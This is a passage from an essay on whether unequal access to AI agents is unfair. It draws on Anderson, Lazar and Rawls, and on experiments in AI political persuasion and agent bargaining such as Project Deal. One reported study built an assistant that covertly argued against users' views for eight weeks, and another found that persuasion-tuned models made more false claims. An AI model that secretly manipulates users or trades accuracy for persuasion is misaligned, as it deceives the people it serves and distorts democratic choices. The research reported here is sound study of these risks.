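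Existing rules on AI mostly depend on the purpose of the contest. British school qualifications are supposed to show what the student can do, so the Joint Council for Qualifications, which represents the main exam boards, treats submitting a chatbot's work as one's own as malpractice. Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad may not even use a calculator. Chess players may not consult a computer during an ordinary tournament game, but in 1998 Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in which both had one. The rules were fair to both players, but the match tested something different from ordinary chess. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess a month earlier, and with computers they drew 3–3.

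An employer has to make the same choice. If the successful applicant will use AI every day, it makes sense to test applicants with AI, and the fair way to do that is to give them all the same system. If the employer wants to know what applicants understand unaided, it can hold a supervised test without AI. Banning AI during the test doesn't remove every advantage, because some candidates will have practised for months with a better AI tutor. But those candidates keep what they learned, and it may improve the rest of their lives, so this gap is a reason to give the others a good tutor too.

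### What it would cost to limit the gap

The organiser of a contest can supply equal tools, as the Olympic committee did with the FastSkin swimsuits. In the prize example, this restores even chances. But if the AI costs 20 per contestant and gives each an absolute benefit of 5, the organiser spends 40 to produce benefits worth 10, and neither contestant is more likely to win than if neither had it. The organiser also has to keep the tools up to date and stop the richer side from bringing more.

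Limits on use are cheaper. If both contestants obey, a limit returns each to 50 at almost no expense. Swimmers broke more than forty world records at the 2009 world championships, many of them in polyurethane suits, and the sport's governing body banned such suits from 2010. The drawback of a limit is that people lose whatever good the tool would have done. Brocx's bachelor's thesis, *Cognitive Enhancement and Fairness* (2020), quotes the philosopher John Harris, who asks us to imagine that people had refused to invest in books and literacy until everyone could have them. That is a good argument against withholding AI from a whole society, but it barely applies to a page limit on tribunal submissions.

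Limits can also favour the people they are supposed to restrain, as prescription rules for enhancing drugs do. Universities don't forbid private tutors, as Brocx points out, so a ban on AI in coursework gives an advantage to students whose parents can pay for human help, and to those who cheat without getting caught. A tribunal that banned AI would have taken away David's best means of arguing his case, while the corporate landlord kept its lawyers.

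A tax on heavy use leaves people free to decide whether the AI is worth it. When the absolute benefit is 5, buying the AI is worth a net 10 to each contestant, so a tax of just over 10 would persuade both to go without. But the same tax would also deter someone who valued the AI at 25 and wanted it only to understand her medical letters. It would also deter people competing for small prizes before those competing for large ones. A landlord whose case is worth 1,000 to him would expect to gain 250 from using the AI, so he would pay the tax and then face fewer tenants with AI.

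A government could avoid some of this by exempting the first few million tokens a month, and it could spend the revenue on a guaranteed minimum. But the tax would then fall on the heaviest users, including hospitals and research laboratories, whose work may greatly benefit other people. A token count doesn't show whether an agent was searching for a new drug or drafting eviction notices. Some firms would also buy their computing abroad to avoid the tax.

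Governments could also leave AI alone and make prizes less unequal. Suppose the winner gets 60 and the loser 40. An AI that triples A's performance now raises A's expected result only from 50 to 55, and lowers B's to 45. If the AI has a price of 20 and an absolute benefit of 5, it is no longer worth buying for either of them. Better pay in ordinary jobs would narrow the gap between winning and losing the competition for the best jobs. It would also help people who lose because of illness or bad luck, without requiring anyone to monitor how people use computers.

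Unequal prizes do have uses, though. High pay gives people a reason to work hard and draws able people into difficult jobs, so making pay more equal may leave less to share. Some prizes, such as custody of a child, are also hard to divide. Rent is easier to deal with, because a law could limit how far and how often it rises. The landlord's five hundred agents would then have much less to win. But if the limit were too strict, owners might sell their flats instead of letting them, leaving fewer for future tenants.

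## Fourth view: protect equal standing and political equality

A limit on rents would also change how landlords and tenants deal with each other. A tenant whose landlord can raise the rent whenever he likes may think twice before complaining about a broken boiler. People who hold a fourth view, relational equality, think that this dependence is itself the injustice. They think justice requires people to stand as equals, with none able to dominate others, so a gap in AI access is unjust when it gives some people power over others. They might object to the gap between either tenant and the landlord but not to the gap between the two tenants.

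### What it takes to stand as equals

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson set out the best-known version of this view in "What Is the Point of Equality?" (1999), which argues against luck egalitarianism. Arneson (1999), in a reply to her, describes luck egalitarianism's aim as removing, so far as possible, the effects of bad luck that people did not bring on themselves. Anderson objected that this would deny help to people whose troubles came from their own choices and require others seeking help to show that they were helpless or untalented. She compared it to the Poor Laws, under which people got aid only by accepting an inferior status.

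Suppose a woman who can afford an AI subscription ignores AI for years, then faces an eviction case she can't follow. Temkin would see nothing unfair in her lacking an AI agent, because that was her choice. Anderson would still want her to have what she needs to defend herself, because people remain equal citizens even when they choose badly.

Like Sen, Anderson measures what people are able to do. She thinks everyone should have the capabilities they need to escape oppressive relationships and to take part as equals in work, politics and public life. For most capabilities, people need enough rather than equal amounts. Votes have to be equal, but an American citizen who can read English doesn't also need to understand obscure literary theory. Being bad at cards doesn't make anyone oppressed unless skill at cards decides a person's status.

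The card example suggests two ways to deal with unequal AI. A government can give everyone an agent good enough to protect their standing, or it can make sure that nobody loses standing by having a weaker agent. A landlord who needs a good reason and a court's permission to evict has less power over his tenants, however many agents he runs. Equal access would not achieve this, because an employer who uses the same model as a worker can still sack the worker.

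Anderson also disagrees with Nozick about consent. She thinks private domination takes away people's freedom even if they agreed to it, and that contracts that permanently give up basic freedoms are void. A lease might require a tenant to settle every dispute with the landlord's agent and forbid her to use her own. Nozick would uphold it if nobody had forced or deceived her. Anderson's rule about contracts doesn't strictly cover a lease, which is temporary, but her reasoning counts against the clause if every flat the tenant can afford has the same one.

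The view works less well where nobody dominates anybody, as with the pensioner and the hospital letter. Anderson counts knowing one's circumstances and options among the basic conditions of acting for oneself, so the pensioner would have some claim to help, but that claim has little to do with power. It is also hard to say how much power is too much. A landlord with a better AI agent will always have some edge, and whether that edge amounts to domination depends on the tenant's ability to appeal, get advice or move.

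### Power over everyone who uses the same system

A person can dominate someone by controlling the system they both use, even without a better agent than theirs. Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, calls systems that connect people "algorithmic intermediaries". These include search engines, social networks and AI assistants when people deal with one another through them. He defines power, roughly, as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options, beliefs and desires.

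A company that runs an intermediary has power over its users because it can ban them or take choices away. It also affects the power users have over one another. For example, a landlord who answers tenants only through an agent like Olivia can make complaining slow and tiring without ever refusing to listen. Over time, these systems also change wider social structures, such as how people find work or follow politics.

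Go-betweens have always had some power. Lazar's example is Iago, who ruins Othello by controlling what Othello believes about his wife. But Iago could deceive only a few people at a time, whereas Mark Zuckerberg could decide to change how Facebook's News Feed treated political posts for billions of users. It is also easier to hold someone responsible for this kind of power than for the power built into a language or an economic system, which nobody in particular can change. A company can change its model quickly, and the public can ask it to justify what it did.

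Lazar applies this to AI safety training as well. He points out that the real target of training a model to refuse bomb-making instructions is the user, who loses an option, though people usually describe it as controlling the model. Few people would want that option, but the same method could stop an assistant from explaining how to organise a rent strike, and users might never notice.

If a government gave every tenant the same agent, the tenants would be more equal with one another, but a single supplier would have power over them all. Frazier objected to Sam Altman's plan for much the same reason. Lazar thinks people gain too much from these systems to abolish algorithmic power, but that those who hold it need justified aims, legitimate procedures and the authority to use it. He judges this power by its effect on individual liberty, relational equality and collective self-determination,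 meaning people's ability to jointly shape the rules they live under.

### Why Rawls is stricter about politics

Rawls distinguished having a liberty from what it is worth to the person who has it. Two citizens may have the same right to stand for office, but it is worth more to the one who can pay for a campaign. For most liberties, Rawls accepted unequal worth as long as the economy met his difference principle. In his Tanner Lecture *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*, he made an exception for the political liberties, which must have "fair value", meaning that everyone, rich or poor, has a fair opportunity to hold office and influence political decisions.

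One of his reasons is that the political process has "limited space". A government minister who spends the afternoon with one lobby can't spend it with another, whereas one person's freedom of worship doesn't reduce anyone else's. Political influence is therefore largely a positional good, and without a guarantee, richer people could combine to crowd the others out. His other reason is that the political process produces the laws that govern everything else, so if the rich controlled it, they could undo the fair economic arrangements meant to protect the poor.

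The difference principle can't prevent this, because the inequalities it permits may be large enough to distort politics. Suppose AI agents made buildings so much cheaper to run that rents fell and the poorest tenants were better off than under any other system. The difference principle would allow landlords to keep their agents. But if those agents also helped landlords get the housing laws they wanted, the tenants' political liberties would lose their fair value, and Rawls would object despite the lower rents.

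Rawls didn't extend the guarantee to every liberty. If the state had to make religious freedom worth the same to everyone, it would have to pay for the distant pilgrimages and magnificent cathedrals that some people believe God requires of them. He thought this would cause bitter conflict. He also didn't think politics was the best way to spend a life, and expected most citizens to care more about other things. What matters is that the political process is open to them on roughly equal terms.

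The fair value of political liberty is a demanding standard. Edmundson, in *What is the Argument for the Fair Value of Political Liberty?* (2020), says that Rawls's theory rules out welfare-state capitalism because that system disregards fair value, although Rawls never clearly explained why fair value should be guaranteed. A country could tax the rich, give every citizen a good AI agent and still fail the standard if the rich could still buy laws. Rawls suggested keeping political parties independent of private wealth and having society pay much of the cost of elections. Beyond that, he expected people to learn by trial and error.

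### Does money buy persuasive power?

Rich groups could use better AI to persuade voters, analyse campaign data, lobby officials, flood regulators with comments or sue the government. Researchers have studied persuasion by far the most. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 models. People rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after discussing it with a chatbot for about nine minutes on average. The researchers compared their answers with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. Chatting was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from the same model. In one of the experiments, more than a third of the effect remained a month later.

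If the largest models were much more persuasive, political influence would tend to go to whoever could pay for them. Size helped, but only by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. Post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from a huge body of text, could matter more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the researchers believed were the same size differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points. A developer would need about 160 times as much computing power to get the same gain from size alone.

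| Change to the chatbot | Extra persuasion, in points | What the persuader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in training | 1.6 | A much larger training budget |
| A hundred times the computing power | 3.2 (projected) | A training budget few could afford |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | 3.5 | Access to the developer's newer version |
| A second model to choose the replies of an open-weight model | 2.3 | Many recorded conversations |
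| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | A few lines of text |
| Information about the person | 0.4 | Personal data |

The researchers also took Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop, and trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn the small model wrote at least 12 replies, and the second model chose one. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which the researchers estimate took about fifty times as much computing power to train.

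Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build very persuasive chatbots. But the second model was a version of GPT-4o, and it learned from 56,283 conversations with recruited participants. A tenants' union could hardly afford to collect that many, though it could use a trained model that someone else had published. Collecting them would be much easier for a company that already records millions of conversations. The advantage may therefore go to whoever has the best data on what changes people's minds, rather than the most chips. The researchers also warn that powerful groups could gain a lot from private access to the best post-training.

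Tests on newer models also suggest that general ability is a poor guide to persuasiveness. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), seven models argued about immigration or the minimum wage with some of the 19,145 participants. In the first experiment, the chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. Grok 4 was the least persuasive model overall, although at its release it had scored about twice as high as an earlier OpenAI model on a very hard academic exam. In the second experiment, it shifted 10.7% of people on the minimum wage, compared with 16.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

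Instructing chatbots to use facts didn't reliably make them more persuasive. It helped Claude and Grok but cut GPT-5's effect from about 20 points to 11. Someone who wants the most persuasive chatbot therefore has to test it on people, and a rich campaign can run more tests than a poor one.

Making AI more persuasive can also make it less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Rival campaigns that both sought the largest persuasive effect might gain no advantage over each other while exposing voters to more false claims.

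### Getting voters into the conversation

The participants in these experiments had agreed to talk about politics. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) describes another experiment, conducted before the 2024 US presidential election, whose participants had also agreed to this. A chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of adverts tested in earlier elections. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

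For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built an assistant with web search and other ordinary features, and paid 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for their own purposes. After four weeks they divided the users at random. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used an ordinary assistant and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

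The open conversation moved views by 0.36 standard deviations, while eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved them by 0.034. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, that would have meant a difference of about 21 percentage points for the open conversation and 1 point for hidden persuasion, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users in the hidden-persuasion group never saw it, even after the researchers added features that encouraged talk about the economy. Users who had more of these conversations didn't change their minds more. The group as a whole rated the assistant as more biased and was less willing to keep using it, so some users did notice something.

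The result makes it less likely that an AI company could secretly swing an election with a small change to its chatbot's instructions. It doesn't rule out stronger methods, since the researchers deliberately kept the assistant subtle and didn't train it to persuade. Even a one-point effect could decide a close race. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it, so they would expect less movement on an issue such as abortion.

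Chatbots also seem to have had few opportunities to influence voters during the 2026 midterm campaign. Anthropic analysed 250,000 American conversations with Claude from the last week of September. According to figures that Velez and colleagues cite, about 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. Conversations that touched on politics or social issues more broadly made up 5.75%. These figures cover only one company's users, who are richer than average. CyberScoop reported that voters were increasingly asking chatbots about the elections, that state and local sources still gave more complete information, and that campaigns were using deepfakes of their opponents.

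The experiments suggest that persuasive chatbots are becoming cheap, but that there are still few people willing to talk to them about politics. A rich campaign can buy attention by paying for adverts, canvassers, or perhaps people's time, as the researchers did. A poorer campaign with the same model therefore wouldn't have the same audience.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Tappin and colleagues (2026) found that chatbots could persuade people to sign real petitions and give money to charity. Among their 14,779 participants, they found no evidence of a correlation between the effects on opinions and the effects on actions. A campaign that wants signatures might therefore need quite different tests from one that wants to change opinions.

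### Campaign staff, mass comments and lawsuits

AI can help with lobbying and campaign work, which don't depend on persuading millions of reluctant listeners. A lobbyist needs to reach only a few officials, whose job is to listen. An AI agent that reads every draft bill, predicts which committee members are undecided and writes each of them a separate briefing does work that used to need a team. Campaigns can also use AI to sort canvassers' notes and decide which doors to knock on. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) describes professional campaigners using AI mainly to speed up their traditional tactics. There are no large experiments measuring how much influence better AI adds to this work, as there are for persuasion.

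Mass comments to regulators were a problem before chatbots. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked the public about its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had produced about 8.5 million of them, and one college student who opposed the repeal had sent 7.7 million with automated software.

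It was already easy to submit comments on proposed rules in bulk, and one student could nearly match an industry's total. AI would make it easy to submit many comments that all differ from one another and make serious points. American agencies have to respond to significant comments rather than count them like votes, and people who sue over a new rule often argue that the agency ignored an important objection. A company could have AI agents search a 2,000-page proposal for every weak point, file hundreds of objections and then use any unanswered ones in court. Tenants' groups could do this too, but it helps whoever benefits from delay, which is often the industry that the rule would restrain.

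Officials' time would then become the scarce resource. Suppose ten officials each read 50 comments a day for 60 working days, for a total of 30,000. If agents send three million, the officials will read only one in a hundred. They may give priority to organisations they already know, which favours established lobbies. Or they may have an AI summarise the comments, which gives power to whoever decides what the summary leaves out. *Agentic Inequality* also warns that coordinated agents could overwhelm public consultations, and that the apparent will of the public could increasingly reflect who had the means to delegate political work to machines.

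### Wealth bought influence before AI

Critics can reply that none of this is new. The political scientists Larry Bartels and Martin Gilens found that US senators' votes and federal policy follow the preferences of the richest fifth of Americans more closely than those of middle- and low-income citizens. If rich people use AI to do a little more of what they already do, the problem is their wealth, and limits on donations or lobbying would address it more directly than rules about AI.

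Cheap AI might even help the less powerful side more. For example, a tenants' union with 200 members and one part-time organiser might have six weeks to reply to a 400-page government housing plan. Previously, the union would have written a short letter, while the landlords' association hired consultants. With a good agent, the organiser can find the ten pages that matter and send a detailed reply. The association gains less because its consultants could already do this work. *Agentic Inequality* describes the same possibility for activists, who could use agents to draft policy proposals and manage campaigns. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield and colleagues, 2024) likewise pairs each danger with an opportunity. It covers whether citizens can make informed choices, how elections and other democratic procedures work, and whether the principles behind democracy survive.

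Whether AI narrows the gap depends on what held the weaker side back. A cheap agent could help the union a great deal if it lacked expert labour, but would change little if it lacked donations, personal contacts or an audience. Rawls's limited space also matters because when every group can send a detailed reply, such a reply no longer stands out, and the minister may go back to listening to people she has met. Cheap AI could therefore equalise the quality of political arguments more than their influence.

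AI raises one problem that ordinary wealth doesn't. A rich donor has to persuade staff to carry out a plan, and some may refuse or talk to a journalist, whereas someone with five hundred agents needs fewer people to agree. A few companies also supply the assistants that people of every political opinion rely on. Velez and colleagues suggest that hidden persuasion by such a company would be weak. But the company could also decide which campaigns got its best agents and what those agents refused to do, and donation limits wouldn't affect either decision.

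### Disclosure, limits and agents for citizens

Disclosure is the mildest remedy. A law could require campaigns to say when voters are talking to an AI and who is paying for it, and require lobbying firms to report the submissions their AI agents write. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's answers, so independent auditors could ask the same questions every week and look for changes. That would be a good check on the few companies that supply most chatbots, but it would work less well for a model that a campaign ran privately and showed only to chosen voters.

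Labels might also put the poorer side at a disadvantage. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), people in the United States and Britain imagined that a campaign had contacted them about an issue they cared about, through either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot. They reacted worse to the chatbot, an effect the paper calls an "AI penalty". If this holds in real campaigns, a group that can afford human canvassers would avoid the penalty, while a small group that relied on an agent would face it every time. It would be fairer to require every campaign to name its funders, whether it uses people or machines.

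Limits on automated lobbying could follow the rules for tribunals. A regulator could cap the length of comments, accept only one from each organisation and its subsidiaries, and have officials read a random sample of individuals' comments in full, so that there was no advantage in sending thousands of copies. It would need to check that commenters were real people, which might deter some with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as workers criticising their employer. People could still submit an AI's argument as their own, but these rules would put a citizen with a free chatbot and one with a $100 plan on much more equal terms.

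In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the US Supreme Court struck down limits on campaign spending, rejecting the idea that government may restrict some people's speech to strengthen the relative voice of others. Rawls criticised the decision because it ignored the fair value of political liberty. Under the Court's reasoning, a cap on how many AI agents a campaign could use to write its messages might well fail too. A government agency's rules about its own comment process would be easier to defend.

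Public-interest agents would add to what citizens can do without restricting anyone. *Agentic Inequality* suggests agents that would fill in forms and pursue the benefits people are entitled to. For political equality, they would also need to explain bills, find the right official and help people object to government actions. A ministry shouldn't control an agent meant to challenge it, so Parliament could fund an independent body, as many countries do for legal aid, and let citizens choose among several suppliers so that no single company shaped everyone's political advice. Tenants' unions might make better use of the money than individuals would, because they already have members willing to turn up.

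An AI agent can get a tenant's argument to the right official, but it can't make a minister take it seriously. Citizens' assemblies, in which people chosen by lot hear evidence and discuss a question, would help with that because no one can buy a seat. Lobbyists could still influence which experts the members heard, but every member would hear the same evidence, and a tenant who couldn't afford an agent would be as likely to be chosen as her landlord.

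## How much of the gain from better AI comes at other people's expense

Citizens' assemblies and university courses have a fixed number of places, so each person who gets one keeps somebody else out. If people mostly use better AI to win things like these, a subscriber's gain is usually another person's loss. Giving her neighbour a decent agent then does little for him, because he still loses to people with better ones, and supporters of limits are right that the gap itself does harm. If people mostly use AI to understand a diagnosis or build something useful, he loses nothing when she upgrades, and a guaranteed minimum may be enough. Defending markets by pointing to spillovers also depends on people mostly using AI in this second way, but Nozick's argument from entitlement doesn't. Relational egalitarians care more about who loses to whom than about how much of the gain comes at others'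 expense.

One way to measure the harm is to divide what other people lose by what the user gains. Suppose the owner of an old bicycle would part with it for $30 and a buyer would pay up to $80. A sale at any price in between leaves them $50 better off in total. If the owner gets a better AI agent and the price rises from $38 to $65, she gains $27 and the buyer loses $27, so her whole gain comes at his expense. If the better agent instead finds a buyer for a bicycle that would otherwise have gone unsold, both people gain. The $38 and $65 prices come from an experiment with AI agents.

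### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a marketplace that the company ran in December 2025 for 69 employees in its San Francisco office. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their AI agents to bargain. Each agent had $100 to spend, and the agents posted listings and haggled on Slack without consulting the employees again.

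The company ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then its frontier model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, and nobody knew which model they had. Only the deals from one of the all-Opus markets were carried out. Agents in that market struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to hand over the goods.

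In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku, a large difference given that the average person in the real market took part in only about five. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as the seller and paid $2.45 less as the buyer than a Haiku agent did. Each advantage was about a fifth of the median price of $12, and the mean price was about $20. The same folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to its results.

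The price differences are transfers, because every extra dollar for a seller came from a buyer. The extra deals are harder to classify. Some may have been trades that would not otherwise have happened, which benefit both sides. In others, an Opus agent may have bought a snowboard before a Haiku agent could. Comparing people within one market can't show which happened more often. Items that Opus agents listed were about 7 percentage points more likely to sell, but the difference was not statistically significant.

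The participants were volunteers from a single company, selling to colleagues for small sums, and some had asked their agents to be nice. Both models came from the same developer. The price comparison covers only completed sales, so it may overstate the effect if Opus agents were better at finding promising trades. Still, Anthropic assigned the models at random, and people really owned the goods. The experiment is good evidence that a better model can get a better price, but weak evidence of how much it would gain from a stranger or a firm.

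### A smaller slice or a smaller pie

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun et al., 2025) had nine models bargain over cars, electronic devices and property in a simulated market. The seller's agent knew an estimated wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent had a budget. The study also paired a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, with three weak ones. Compared with negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, sellers with a weak model took in 9.5% less on average, and buyers with a weak model paid about 2% more. The average price was about $1.4 million, so these figures mostly reflect the property deals. On a $400,000 flat, 2% would be $8,000.

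The seller's model mattered much more than the buyer's. The average discount varied by 14.9 percentage points across seller models facing a GPT-3.5 buyer, but by only 2.6 points across buyer models facing a GPT-3.5 seller. In shops the firm is nearly always the seller, so if this pattern holds, a shopper might gain little by upgrading her agent.

This experiment can't show whether weak agents shrink the total gain, because it is a zero-sum game over price. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) uses a game in which the total can change. A manufacturer makes a product for 30 a unit, a retailer sells it for 60, and only the retailer knows whether demand is high or low. They bargain over both the quantity and the payment, and agreeing on the wrong quantity leaves less profit to share.

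In 720 negotiations, the strongest models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba achieved 98.9% of the highest possible profit when each bargained with a copy of itself. Pairing OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with its smaller GPT-5-mini did not reduce the total profit, but it substantially changed how the two sides split it. Mixed pairs achieved 96.8% of the highest possible profit, compared with 96.1% for pairs using the same model, a difference that could easily be chance.

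| Buyer's model | Seller's model | Buyer's share of the profit | Seller's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 41.9% | 58.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | 35.2% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 62.1% |

A seller who keeps GPT-5-mini loses about 10 points when the buyer upgrades, and a buyer who keeps it loses about 7 points when the seller upgrades. In the prize example, an AI that caused losses of this size would multiply its owner's performance by about 1.3 to 1.5, so the weaker side would need spillovers worth 7 to 10 out of 100 to be no worse off. This loss matters, but it is much smaller than it would be if the AI tripled performance.

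With much weaker models, the total profit shrinks as well. The oldest and cheapest models in the study achieved 91.0% of the possible profit. In 19.2% of their negotiations, one side accepted a contract that lost it money, although its instructions forbade this. The strongest models never did so when bargaining with copies of themselves. Nearly all the loss-making contracts came from two models that don't reason step by step before answering. Guaranteeing everyone a minimum quality of AI would therefore do a lot of good by getting people past the level where these mistakes are common. Above that level, the weaker side loses mainly because it gets a smaller share of the profit, and a minimum can't prevent that.

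Two of the study's findings suggest that the most capable model isn't necessarily the best bargainer. Alibaba's strongest model, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27% of the profit when it sold to the strongest models of the other two companies. Liang and Xu also told the agents in their instructions how costly delay would be, and this accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the profit was split, compared with 8% for model capability. Outside the laboratory, the side that can afford to wait is often the richer one. A landlord with fifty flats can leave one empty for a month, while a tenant whose lease ends on Friday has to sign a new one by then.

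### When both sides gain

Negotiators often miss terms that both would like, usually because each is afraid to reveal what they want. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026), 344 Americans negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web address. After some pairs agreed on a deal, a neutral AI model interviewed each person privately and proposed a revised version, which replaced the original only if both accepted. Both accepted 87% of the time. The revisions seldom changed the price and mostly added other terms. After the price is settled, a buyer can safely admit that she has a launch date to meet, and the seller may also want a quick sale.

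People may even gain from other people's agents. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, with each colour worth a different amount to each player. In one version, players could hand their turns to an agent. Those who never used it to make offers still earned 21.6% more than people in groups without AI. In this game, people without AI tend to propose cautious one-for-one swaps, and the agents proposed bigger trades that left more for everyone. However, the difference in earnings was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The people who turned the agent down may also have already been better bargainers.

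The neutral model worked for both sides, and the chip traders had been overlooking good trades. A landlord's agent, by contrast, works only for the landlord and negotiates mainly over rent. Agents are therefore more likely to produce shared gains when people have several things to trade and value them differently.

### Uses that take little from anyone

Some uses of AI involve no competition. A retired man who learns Portuguese with an AI tutor so he can read novels doesn't make anyone else's Portuguese worse.

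Medical information can also help one person without making others worse off, although the benefit may be small. In 2025 Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford reported an experiment in which about 1,300 people worked through invented medical cases. Those who used a chatbot were no better at identifying the likely illness than those who used their usual sources, even though the models did well when they answered alone. Newer models may help more, but they might still do little for a patient who leaves out an important symptom.

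In science, most of the benefit of better AI goes to people other than the scientist, because anyone can use a published discovery. Scientists do compete for grants, jobs and the credit for being first, and a laboratory with a better model may beat its rival to a new treatment by six months. That hurts the rival, but patients get the treatment sooner. Limiting the gap in access to AI would protect a few researchers but leave a much larger group worse off.

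### Sorting five uses

The table ranks five uses by the share of the gain that comes at other people's expense, from largest to smallest. The ranking is a judgement, and the evidence is much better for some placings than for others.

| Use | Part of the gain at others' expense | Basis for the placing |
|---|---|---|
| University admission | Nearly all | Places are limited, and a study of real applications shows how AI affects them |
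| Litigation | Most | What one side wins, the other usually pays |
| Salary negotiation | Probably more than half | Experiments with agents bargaining over other things |
| Software building | Probably less than half | Evidence on who gains from innovation, and many programs compete with nothing |
| Health advice | Little | Reasoning about how people use it |

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied 7,462 applications to an American master's programme. In the 2025 cycle, 56% of applicants sent at least one essay that detection software classified as mainly AI-written, although the programme forbade it. Essays had improved since ChatGPT appeared, especially those from international applicants. But better essays don't create more places, so if a better essay wins one applicant a place, another applicant must lose one.

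In practice, using AI seems to have hurt applicants. In the 2023 and 2024 cycles, each AI-written essay was associated with a 1.5-point lower chance of admission after the researchers adjusted for hundreds of other characteristics. Admissions officers could often recognise AI writing and marked it down. The adjustment may have missed relevant differences between applicants, and the study covers only one programme. If the penalty is real, it falls on people whose AI writing is easy to spot, and applicants with a better model or a human tutor might escape it.

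Contests of this kind can also leave people worse off overall. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) uses data from the freelancing site Freelancer.com to simulate a market in which AI has made written applications useless as evidence of ability. In the simulation, employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and the total benefit to workers and employers fell by 1%. Able applicants may be worse off even if employers can still identify them. In the model in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026), AI makes strong applications easier to imitate, so the ablest people have to produce still more impressive ones, and the extra effort can outweigh the time that AI saves them.

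Litigation ranks next, below admission. Damages move money from one side to the other, but a good submission can also help a court decide correctly or persuade both sides to settle early, which saves everyone time. A gain at someone else's expense can also be just. Every dollar that David won came from his landlord, who had no right to it. So even when we know how much of a gain is positional, we still have to ask whether the people who lost were entitled to what they lost.

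The closest evidence on salaries comes from the bargaining experiments, none of which involved wages. A raise comes out of the employer's profits or the money for colleagues' raises. But a job, like the sale of the web address, has many terms besides money. Working from home one day a week may be worth a lot to an employee and cost the firm almost nothing, so an agent that finds such terms can help both sides.

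Less of the gain comes at other people's expense when AI is used to build software. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity*, expect that agents will let people do many things they would never have attempted, such as having a small program written for one purpose. A shopkeeper whose new program sorts her invoices takes nothing from the shop next door. Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep little of the value they create also suggests large benefits to others. But firms do build software to take customers from one another, and some of the extra sales that Anthropic's staff made with agents may have come from its rivals.

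Health advice ranks last because one person's understanding of an illness doesn't reduce another's. But where care is scarce, a patient whose AI agent checks for cancelled appointments every minute will see the specialist sooner, and somebody else will wait longer. A clinic could prevent this by offering cancelled slots to patients in order of need.

These classifications support limits in particular contests, such as admissions and lawsuits, and a guaranteed minimum for health advice and much software. They don't give a figure for AI as a whole, which would require knowing how much value people get from each use. Counts of messages or tokens don't measure that value, since a tenant may benefit more from a single tribunal submission than from a year of recipes.

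### Losses that people don't notice

The people with the weaker model in Project Deal lost money, but they apparently couldn't tell. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant that it favoured neither side. Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's averaged 4.06. Satisfaction was slightly but not significantly higher with Opus. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the two results, 17 preferred Opus's and 11 preferred Haiku's, a difference that chance could easily produce.

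Perhaps a few dollars didn't matter to them, or perhaps people judge a price by what they had hoped for. A seller who would have accepted $35 for her bicycle is content with $38 because she doesn't know that another agent would have got her $65.

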